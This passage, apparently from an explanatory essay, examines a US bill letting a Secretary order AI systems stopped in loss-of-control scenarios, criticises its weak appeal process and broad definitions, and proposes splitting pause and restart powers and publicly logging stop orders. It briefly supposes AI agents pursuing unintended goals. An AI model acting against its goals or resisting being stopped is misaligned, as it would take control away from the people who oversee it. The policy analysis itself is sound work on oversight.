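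These safeguards have weaknesses, so the concern is reasonable even though "on a whim" overstates what the bill allows. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the request goes to the same Secretary who gave the order, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also broad. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the power as one for systems "that can cause catastrophic harm", but the definition sets no minimum level of harm. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could claim that a minor malfunction was an unintended goal, and the company might have to wait for a court to disagree.

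Even without a government order, companies can misuse the power to stop an agent. A model supplier might ban the account of an agent that competes with its products. An operator could threaten to freeze a trading agent unless depositors accepted worse terms. An intruder who stole the stop key could do the same, or halt many agents at once if they all shared one key.

Removing the stop would prevent some of this abuse, but not abuse by the host. It would also remove the remedy for faults, which are much more common in the published record than malicious shutdowns. It would be better to limit what each holder can do. One person could be allowed to pause the agent, since speed matters and others can reverse a pause. Restarting the agent, changing its code or moving its money could require several people, including a representative of the depositors. EU law already requires more than one person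 for one kind of decision. Under Article 14, a deployer generally can't act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two qualified people have confirmed it.

Publishing every use of the stop would also help. If the agent's code recorded each stop order on a public blockchain before obeying it, depositors could see which key was used and when. They could then question the key's holder or move their money elsewhere, provided the code let them withdraw it during a pause. Otherwise, even a holder who could only pause the agent could lock up their money and demand something for its release.
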